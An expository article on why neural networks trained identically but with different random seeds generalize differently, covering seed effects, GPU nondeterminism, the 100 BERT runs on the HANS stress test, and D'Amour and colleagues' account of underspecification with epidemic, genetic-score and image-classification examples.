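# Why identically trained models generalize differently, and whether their mechanisms differ

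## What identically trained models share and where chance enters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures the network's error on those examples. Nearly every training procedure uses random numbers, and a single number called the random seed determines which ones. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights, even when they share the same architecture, data, objective and settings.

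The two resulting models usually score about the same on an ordinary test, but they may answer individual questions differently, and they can behave very differently on data unlike their training data. It is therefore risky to treat one trained model as representative of all the others the same procedure could have produced. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact, which is a single trained model, and the procedure that produced it. An experiment on one model supports conclusions about that model, and further runs are needed to learn whether they hold for the procedure.

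### What a random seed fixes

Computers take their "random" numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. A training run uses these numbers at several points. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) list the main ones: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, random changes to the examples (such as flipping an image left to right), and dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each step.

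In language models, the seed can change the training examples themselves. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small English models many times with software that shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. A new seed therefore produces different sequences, cut at different places in the same text.

Summers and Dinneen found that the initial weights affected results about as much as other sources of chance in training. They trained an image classifier on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, varying one source at a time, with 100 runs for each. Whichever source varied, accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. Yet two models from the same batch of runs gave different labels to between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images on average. This disagreement rate shows that models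 with nearly the same accuracy can still differ on many individual images. For the same reason, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measures the spread of overall scores separately from consistency on individual inputs.

The sources of chance have such similar effects because training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network had an accuracy of 41.27%, against 30.85% for the original. Both finished near 90%. Over many runs, one-bit changes produced roughly as much variation as all the other sources together, so any source that changes the weights at all will produce at least that much. Because of this amplification, the effects of the sources also do not add up like independent errors. In an image-classification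 experiment with a single pass through the data, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that varying one source alone gave 60–75% of the variance from varying all three. If the three contributions were independent, their shares would add up to 100%.

When chance enters training also matters, though how much depends on the measure. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one of them slightly, and then trained both with identical randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to separate solutions, but the same change later did not. Summers and Dinneen had found a much weaker effect of timing. Accuracy varied nearly as much across runs when they kept everything identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data as when randomness differed from the start. But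 in their experiment, randomness then differed for the rest of training, a much larger disturbance than a single change.

It is unsettled whether the initial weights or the randomness during training matters more in a given case. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a 163-million-parameter language model under different seeds, with only three runs per condition, and found that the initial weights affected the test loss more than later randomness such as dropout (standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.009). Results from PolyPythias models in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggest that data order matters slightly more. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that the two sources had about equal influence on how small networks behaved on unfamiliar data, and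 that either one alone shifted accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

### Why one seed can still give two models

Fixing the random seed does not always make training reproducible. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most training, split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which they combine the partial sums can vary between runs.

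Each discrepancy is tiny. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation from a widely used NVIDIA software library. Yet variation from this library alone caused as much disagreement between finished models as a new set of initial weights. No seed controls this variation, so the user can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with every seeded source of chance removed, repeated runs on ordinary processors agreed on every prediction, but runs on specialised hardware still did not.

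A training run can be repeated exactly on matching hardware with the right settings. Thomas ran the same code with the same seed on two rented machines of the same type, more than a month apart, and got weights identical to the last bit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call this determinism and reserve "reproducibility" for the stronger property of getting the same result on different hardware. Using the same seed does not ensure reproducibility, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each turn it into a different sequence of random numbers. The order of the data can also change with the number of machines sharing the work. Donaghy and colleagues had to impose a fixed order on all of these steps before anyone could replay their 1.6-billion-parameter training run exactly on other equipment.

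"Same seed" means the same random choices, but it guarantees the same model only under controlled conditions.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Many language models go through two stages of training. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for a particular task, often with a small new output layer. Each stage has its own seed, so studies of "different seeds" can be referring to either stage.

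In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started every run from the same pretrained copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They varied only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the fine-tuning examples, so all of their models shared any effects of chance during pretraining. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which lets an analyst separate the variation due to pretraining from the variation due to fine-tuning.

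Changing the random seed should affect fine-tuning less than training from scratch. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although the gap varied considerably between tasks and more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable.

Evidence about pretraining seeds is scarcer, mainly because pretraining is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses one run per configuration in its main experiments because computing power was limited. In a side check, three models with three billion parameters, trained from different seeds, had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks, a gap of at most 0.5 points. On one grammar test, the same models differed by up to 1.6 points.

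### Terms for behaviour and for internals

An ordinary test set contains new examples from the same source as the training data. McCoy and colleagues call success on these examples in-distribution generalization. Out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs in some definite way. They might be images from another hospital's scanner, or sentences built so that a shortcut that worked in training gives the wrong answer.

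A stress test is an evaluation designed to reveal something about a model that an ordinary test set cannot. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses several designs. One compares a model's performance across subgroups of the test data, such as patients of different skin types. Another measures average performance after a deliberate shift in the data, such as noise added to every image. A third edits single inputs in ways that should not matter and checks whether the output changes.

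A stress test aims to uncover a model's generalization rule, the input-output rule it follows on out-of-distribution data. In a small example, Li and colleagues trained networks to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in training was properly nested, like (()), and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both "the brackets nest" and "the counts match" fit this data perfectly. The string )( separates the two rules because its counts match but its brackets do not nest. A network that labels it valid is following the counting rule, at least on that string.

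A rule of this sort describes what a model does but not its mechanism, which is the internal computation that causes the outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect, because a correlation between an internal pattern and an output is not enough.

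Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, holds a list of numbers for every token, called a representation. Attention heads pass information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across the tokens available to it, and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. Some heads have a function that is easy to describe. For example, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that direct most of their attention to the immediately preceding token. Each layer contains several heads, and their numbering is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer three in one training run to match the head in the same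 position in another.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average value, and checking how the model's answers change. If performance drops, the component was probably doing something useful. However, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that one natural way to program an ablation blanks out numbers in which the outputs of all the heads have already mixed, so it does not isolate the intended head. Even a correct ablation needs comparison with the removal of similar heads.

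### A model with two weights

All of this fits into a model small enough to work out by hand. Let the output be y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that in every training example the two inputs are equal and the correct answer is their common value. An example is then (x, x) with target x, and the squared error is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² x².

Any pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 makes the training error zero. A test set from the same source also has x₁ = x₂, so every such pair gets a perfect test score too. Training never covered the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. The output there is w₁ − w₂, which the data do not constrain.

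| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) | Output at (1, 1) after setting w₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The initial weights determine which row training produces. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to how fast the error changes with it. Here that rate is the same for both weights, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1)x², so every step moves them by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. That difference is the model's output at the unfamiliar input (1, −1), so the random initial weights set this output, and more training on the same kind of data will not alter it. A run that starts at (0.6, −0.4) ends at (1, 0), while one that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), the perfect solution with the smallest weights.

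D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure "underspecified" when it leaves such a choice open, and their paper includes a real linear model with a similar problem. Polygenic risk scores predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, some of which nearly always occur together, like x₁ and x₂. The researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives from the groups of linked variants. The scores did about equally well on a mostly British population. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and it was only weakly correlated with performance on the first group (rank correlation 0.135).

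The toy model leaves out two features of real networks. It does not amplify small differences, so a tiny change in its initial weights makes an equally tiny change in its answer. Summers and Dinneen likewise found that single-layer models stay close to their original course after a one-bit change. The toy model also has no hidden layers, so its two weights are its whole mechanism and a different rule means a different pair of weights. That is why the ablation in the last column of the table distinguishes the three solutions as well as the unfamiliar input does. In a network with many layers, behaviour and mechanism can vary separately, and Barez and colleagues note that models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out radically different computations.

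### Where researchers disagree

Researchers agree that identically trained models diverge, but disagree about whether the divergence is more than noise. Two models might differ on scattered borderline inputs, with no pattern. Or they might differ across a whole class of inputs because one counts brackets and the other checks that they nest. Neither an average score nor a disagreement rate alone is enough to distinguish these cases.

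When the difference is systematic, researchers also ask whether it reflects different mechanisms. Two models could have the same components but rely on them to slightly different degrees, enough to change the answer on unfamiliar inputs, or they could have learned different ways of doing the task.

Pretraining is expensive, and much research on the internals of language models examines a single model. Trott gives the example of researchers who identify a circuit, a set of components that together perform some function, in GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. This raises the questions of which other models have that circuit and what would justify saying so. These questions arise even for a second run of GPT-2's training procedure with only the random seed changed.

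## One hundred BERT models fine-tuned on the same data

Early in 2019, a single fine-tuned copy of BERT scored 0% on simple sentence pairs in which the subject and object change places. Later that year, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data. The resulting models scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on such pairs, although all 100 scored almost the same on an ordinary test.

### The inference task and its shortcuts

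The task is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". "I live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", since the speaker might rent a flat. The training data came from MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with 392,702 training pairs from several genres of English.

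A model can do well on MNLI by taking shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three of them and built a stress test called HANS to detect models that use them. The lexical overlap heuristic assumes entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The subsequence heuristic does so only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent heuristic only when that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. MNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against it, because 133 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, and a model could handle them with a separate rule about words like "not".

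For the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", the overlap heuristic gives "entailment" because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A rule based on syntax gives the correct answer, "non-entailment", because the doctor is the visitor in the premise and the lawyer is the visitor in the hypothesis. For the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", both rules correctly give "entailment", so a correct answer does not reveal which one a model follows.

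HANS contains 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce pairs that the heuristic labels correctly and five produce pairs that it labels incorrectly. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as non-entailment. A model that always followed the heuristics would score 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other. Crowd workers, by contrast, scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

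### Similar test scores, different answers on HANS

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained copy of BERT and made three passes through the MNLI training data. They differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

Accuracy on MNLI's 9,815 development examples, which were not used in training, ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, so their disagreement rate was less than half their error rate. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526, so for 72% of the examples the seed did not affect whether the answer was correct. Some of the 526 look mislabelled, and others require counting or world knowledge. In one of the 526, the hypothesis swaps two names from the premise, so the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer.

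Such close agreement depends on the task, even on ordinary test data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, five fine-tuning runs averaged 85% accuracy on a set of yes/no questions and agreed on 94.8% of the answers. On a task that required choosing the more plausible cause or effect, the runs averaged 73% accuracy and agreed on only 67.6% of the answers.

The 100 BERT runs were nearly perfect on the entailed half of HANS, with no run below 93% accuracy for any of the three heuristics. Their accuracy varied more on the non-entailed half.

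| Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five templates | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| – passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all five templates | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
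| Constituent, all five templates | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| – clause after "unless" or a similar word | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |

McCoy and colleagues focused on lexical overlap because scores varied much less in the other categories. But a category average can hide wide variation in one template. The last row covers pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran". Scores on these pairs varied by 56 points across runs, while the average for the constituent category varied by no more than 21, partly because nearly every run failed on some of the other constituent templates.

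The mean accuracy in every row is below the 50% that random guessing between the two labels would score. Nearly all the runs lean towards the heuristic, and they differ mainly in how often they depart from it. They therefore do not divide into some that learned English syntax and others that learned a shortcut. Even the best run on swapped subjects and objects labelled about a third of those pairs as entailment. Some departures from the heuristic may not reflect a better grasp of syntax. On entailed pairs with a conjunction, accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, so the runs sometimes rejected the heuristic's answer, "entailment", when it was correct.

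The ordinary test could not reveal these differences because it contains too few relevant examples. The 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic make up less than one in a thousand of MNLI's training examples. At the same rate, the development set would have about seven such pairs. Getting all seven right instead of all wrong would change the score by 0.07 percentage points, far less than the 1.2-point range between runs.

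### Precursors on artificial tasks

Researchers had already seen such variation in small networks trained on invented tasks. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained a network to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from a set reserved for that symbol. Training sequences had five to ten symbols and no repeats. All 50 runs, which differed only in their seed, scored above 99% on new sequences of the same kind, but their scores on sequences of 11 to 15 symbols ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%.

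Across their 50 runs, scores on long sequences and scores on sequences with repeated symbols had a correlation of −0.71. The run that scored 97.6% on long sequences had the lowest score on repeated symbols, 45.7%. Another scored 0.15% on long sequences and 98.55% on repeated symbols. The seed affected which kind of unfamiliar input a network could handle, so a single score for generalization would have missed much of the difference between runs.

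McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary (a word such as "can" or "will") to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "My walrus that will eat can giggle", and training included no such questions. The researchers trained 100 networks for each of six architectures on each of two small artificial versions of English, 1,200 in all. One architecture used the first auxiliary almost every time, and another strongly favoured the main one. In a third, most runs scored low on using the main auxiliary, but one was nearly perfect. The effect of the seed therefore depends on how strongly the architecture favours one of the rules.

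The largest of these searches covered 50,000 networks, although McCoy and colleagues cite it as 5,000. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained networks on eight lookup tables for three-bit strings and on pairs of those tables applied in sequence, then tested the pairs on inputs left out of training. Average accuracy was 19.6%, but a small share of the networks generalized well. The researchers then ran training 1,000 more times from one of the most successful sets of initial weights and 1,000 more times from one of the least successful. Both sets succeeded about equally often, which suggests that success depended on the order of the examples rather than the initial weights.

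In all three studies, the researchers deliberately excluded certain kinds of example from training. McCoy and colleagues showed that a natural dataset could be just as ambiguous about how a model should generalize, even though nobody had designed it to be.

### Why whole blocks of answers change together

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models ten times each and evaluated them on a dozen stress tests. For the base-size BERT, the standard deviation between runs was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS as a whole, and 3.76 on a test of numerical reasoning. The HANS figure is much smaller than the spread in the table above because it averages over all 30 templates, including the entailed half, where runs barely differ.

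Zhou and colleagues then asked how much of this variation comes from individual answers changing independently. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it does not, and let N be the number of examples. The variance of accuracy across runs then has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part is the variation we would see if each answer changed independently of the others. The second measures how much answers change together. On MNLI, the first part alone would give a standard deviation of 0.18 points, most of the observed 0.24. On HANS, it would give only 0.10 points, compared with the observed 1.51, so nearly all the variation comes from examples whose answers change together, mostly within the same template.

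Across the 100 BERT runs, mean accuracy on swapped subjects and objects was 19%. If the template's 1,000 answers had varied independently, the standard deviation between runs would have been at most 1.2 points. If each run had got all of them right or all of them wrong, it would have been 39 points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points, so large groups of answers changed together from run to run, but not all 1,000 did.

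Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability largely to the test sets, whose templates produce many similar sentences, and recommend more varied test sets. They are right that 1,000 pairs from one template should not count as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, since they all test much the same construction. But the answers would also be correlated if runs differed in how they treat that construction. The decomposition rules out scattered changes on borderline examples as the main cause of the spread on HANS, although it does not explain why one run treats a whole construction differently from another.

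### Many minima, or training cut short?

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights where any small change raises the loss. If many minima fit MNLI equally well and the network has no strong built-in bias toward any of them, then the initial weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. As remedies, they propose models with stronger biases of the right kind or training data that covers more constructions.

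There is good evidence that the training data does not determine which generalization a model learns. BERT did very well on HANS when 30,000 similar pairs, none of them from HANS itself, were added to MNLI. The architecture can therefore handle these constructions, but training on MNLI alone does little to teach it how.

The evidence that the runs had settled into minima is weaker, because they may not have finished learning. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tracked the few MNLI training pairs that resemble the hard cases in HANS. The loss on these pairs took more than 15 passes through the data to approach zero, and accuracy on such pairs levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for MNLI overall. McCoy and colleagues trained for only three passes. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which uses nearly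 the same setup, reports that training beyond ten passes significantly improves HANS scores in every setting tried. The runs may therefore differ partly in how well they had learned a few rare examples when training ended.

One result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that the stopping point explains at most part of the variation. HANS accuracy fluctuates during training, so they used 80% of HANS to pick the best checkpoint (saved copy) from each run and tested it on the remaining 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely fell, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. The runs therefore differed even at their best checkpoints, though only within the length of training that Zhou and colleagues used. A more direct test would be to fine-tune many runs well past ten passes and check whether the spread narrows. Later researchers examined the weights of these same 100 models,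 which also bear on whether the runs occupy separate minima.

### New pretraining runs and larger models

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the variation would grow if each run were also pretrained separately. Sellam and colleagues confirmed this with their 25 pretrained copies of BERT. Fine-tuned models that shared a pretraining run agreed on 88.3% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, while those from different pretraining runs agreed on 81.9%. On MNLI, the drop was smaller, from 93.6% to 90.1%. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

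Larger models rely less on the shortcuts. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found this in three language tasks and traced the advantage to the pretrained models. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) measured the average HANS score and the spread between runs for BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining.

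| Model | Parameters (millions) | Runs | Mean HANS accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 42 | 5 | 52 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 16 | 69 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 3 | 77.8 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 10 | 77.7 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 3 | 82.05 | 1 |

These scores cover both halves of HANS, so always answering "entailment" would earn 50%. On the same scale, the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues average about 57%. BERT-base scores much higher here, though the architecture is the same. Bhargava and colleagues note that other published scores for BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%, and their own runs, which used different training software, averaged only 54%. Details of the training procedure can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

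Runs differ most for the models in the middle of the table. BERT-medium scores close to what a model would get by always answering "entailment", which leaves little room for its runs to differ, and RoBERTa-large scores furthest from that baseline. Variation seems greatest where a model has only partly learned to resist the heuristic, though three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found something similar outside HANS, in language models tested on whether they preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Across 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 configurations, three seeds usually gave nearly the same result, and accuracy tended to be relatively low on the few phenomena where they differed more.

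A model can score higher on HANS and still favor entailment. Bhargava and colleagues inserted random characters into some words of training pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence. This reduced the overlap between the sentences, yet accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 18 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell. This suggests that the models defaulted to "entailment" when their confidence was low.

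The runs of RoBERTa-large could still differ in how they treat a particular construction, even though the standard deviation of their overall scores is only one point. If scores on one template had a standard deviation of 17 points, as BERT's did on swapped subjects and objects, and scores on the other 29 templates did not vary, the standard deviation of the overall score would be less than 0.6 points.

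## The view that training leaves behaviour on new data undetermined

One hundred BERT runs with nearly equal MNLI scores behaved very differently on the hard sentences in HANS. D'Amour and colleagues argue that such differences are common in modern machine learning, including outside language tasks. In their account, none of the runs went wrong. Training and ordinary testing rule out models that predict badly on familiar data, but many models remain, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one a developer gets. Those details therefore also determine any behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure.

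### The set of near-optimal predictors

A predictor is the function from inputs to answers that a trained model computes. Its risk is its average loss over the whole source of the training data, here called P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

In this formula, f is the predictor, (x, y) is an input and its correct answer, drawn at random from P, and ℓ(f(x), y) is the loss for answering f(x). An ordinary test score estimates how well a predictor does on P.

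Let F be the set of all predictors that the architecture can express. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the members of F whose risk is nearly as low as possible. With a tolerance ε, too small for an ordinary test to detect, that is

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where R_min is the lowest risk of any predictor in F. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different members of F*. In the earlier model with two weights, F contains every pair of weights, and F* (with ε set to zero) is the line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

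The words "can return" make this a claim about the procedure as well as the architecture, since a network can express many functions that no training run would produce. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues also count validation as part of the procedure. A developer who adds a stress test and discards the runs that fail it therefore changes the procedure, which can then return fewer members of F*.

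A large F* is a problem when its members differ on inputs the model will receive in use, but harmless if they differ only on inputs that nobody cares about, such as images of pure static. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones the procedure enforces. For example, a clinic may want a classifier that still works after the clinic buys a new camera, but the procedure doesn't check for this if all the test images come from the old one.

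### When every run shares the same defect

Many failures on new data have a different cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they found suspicious, so ink predicted cancer in the training images, and a classifier that ignored it would have scored worse on the ordinary test. F*, the set of predictors with near-optimal risk, therefore contained none that ignored the ink.

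A small change to the two-weight model produces the same kind of failure. Suppose x₂ always equals the correct answer, while x₁ equals the correct answer plus a random measurement error. Only the weights (0, 1) now give the lowest risk. Every run ends there, whatever its initial weights, and all the runs fail on data where x₂ carries no information.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. To fix a structural failure, a developer has to change the data or the objective, which may reduce accuracy on the original test. When the procedure is underspecified, F* already contains a better predictor, so the developer needs only extra information to pick it out, and accuracy on the original test need not fall.

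Comparing seeds helps to tell them apart, but differences between runs are more informative than agreement. If runs with equal test scores behave differently on new data, the training data cannot have determined that behaviour. A failure shared by every run may still not be structural, because training can consistently produce the same bad member of F*. For example, nearly every BERT run failed on the passive sentences in HANS, although getting them right would not have lowered its MNLI score. Runs that differ only in seed also cover only the part of F* that one training procedure reaches, so comparing them probably understates how much the data leave undetermined.

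### An epidemic with several possible peaks

The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper has no neural network in it. The SIR model, a standard description of an epidemic, divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. Write s and i for the fractions who are susceptible and infected, β for the rate of transmission per day, and D for the average number of days a person stays infectious. The infected fraction then changes at the rate

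di/dt = βsi − i/D

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the right-hand side is approximately (β − 1/D)i. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from the first few weeks can determine this rate but not β and D separately, because a disease with a lower β and longer infections can have the same growth rate as one with a higher β and shorter infections.

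They do not share a future. Infections peak when new cases and recoveries balance, which happens when s has fallen to 1/(βD). The product βD is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people that one case infects when everyone is susceptible. *Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks* gives the standard formula for the share of the population infected at the peak:

i_max = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

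The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from D'Amour and colleagues. Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. Each row of the table fits that growth exactly.

| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth (β − 1/D) | R₀ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% |
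| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |

In a city of a million people, about 45,000 would be infected at once in the top row and about 300,000 in the bottom row. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to the early part of an epidemic by gradient descent and found that the predicted course depended on the initial parameter values. Fitting to the early data could not correct a bad initial value of D as long as β could change to compensate.

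More case counts from the same early weeks would barely help a forecaster, who needs another kind of evidence. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* shows that in the SIR model, R₀ can be calculated from the growth rate only with an independent estimate of the infectious period. According to *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, population data easily reveal the early growth rate of a new variant, but estimating the time between one infection and the next generally requires data on individuals, often from within households.

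The ambiguity would eventually resolve as susceptible people run out and the curves separate, but by then the forecast would have lost most of its value. Similarly, a developer who discovers that a model fails on a new camera only after installing it in a clinic has found out too late for the information to be of much use.

### Random features and genetic scores

One could suspect that neural networks show this ambiguity only because training is imperfect, with runs that stop too early or get stuck in different local minima. D'Amour and colleagues answer with a network whose training problem has a single exact solution. A random-feature model has one hidden layer:

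f(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(v_N·x)

The seed sets the vectors v₁ to v_N, which then stay fixed. Each one measures how far the input points in a random direction, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts only the numbers a₁ to a_N. The output is linear in these numbers, so fitting them is ordinary regression, and a small penalty on large values makes the best fit unique.

When the models and the dataset are large, two such models with independent random vectors have practically equal risks on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that a shift in the test inputs, calculated from the first model's vectors, can nevertheless make the first model much worse while hardly affecting the second. A rough intuition is that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a shift aimed at one model's features mostly misses the other's. The models differ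 because the seed gave them different features with which to fit the same data, not because either stopped early or sits in a poor local minimum.

However, this shift was constructed for the proof, which shows only that equal risk on P does not guarantee equal risk elsewhere. There is no reason to expect the change in data at a new hospital to line up with the features of one particular seed. Only experiments can show how far natural changes in the data separate the runs.

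Applying the 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure to people outside a mostly British population is a natural change of that kind. Among linked variants, only some affect the trait, and the rest tend to occur alongside them. A score that uses a variant with no effect of its own works only as long as that variant still occurs with one that does, and how strongly the two are associated differs between populations.

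D'Amour and colleagues built one of the scores with the selection rule of a popular genetics program. It did slightly better than the scores with random picks on the mostly British population, but lost this advantage on people outside that population. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so a score's rank in the first population accounts for about 2% of the variation in its rank in the second. A researcher who chose the best score on the British data would have learned very little about which to use elsewhere.

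The 1,000 scores differ because their inputs were deliberately varied, whereas runs of a neural network differ by seed. The example therefore shows that F* can contain predictors that behave very differently, but not how much predictors from ordinary retraining would vary within it.

### Retraining deep networks

Nobody can write down F* for a deep network, but retraining with new seeds samples from it. D'Amour and colleagues did this in several fields and applied three checks. They measured how much scores varied between runs on a stress test, usually relative to the variation on ordinary test data. Where they had enough runs, they checked whether ordinary test scores predicted stress-test scores, because if they did, a developer could just keep the run with the best ordinary score. They also looked for systematic differences between runs, such as a consistent weakness on one kind of input,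 rather than random errors.

Their clearest case is image classification. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Average accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

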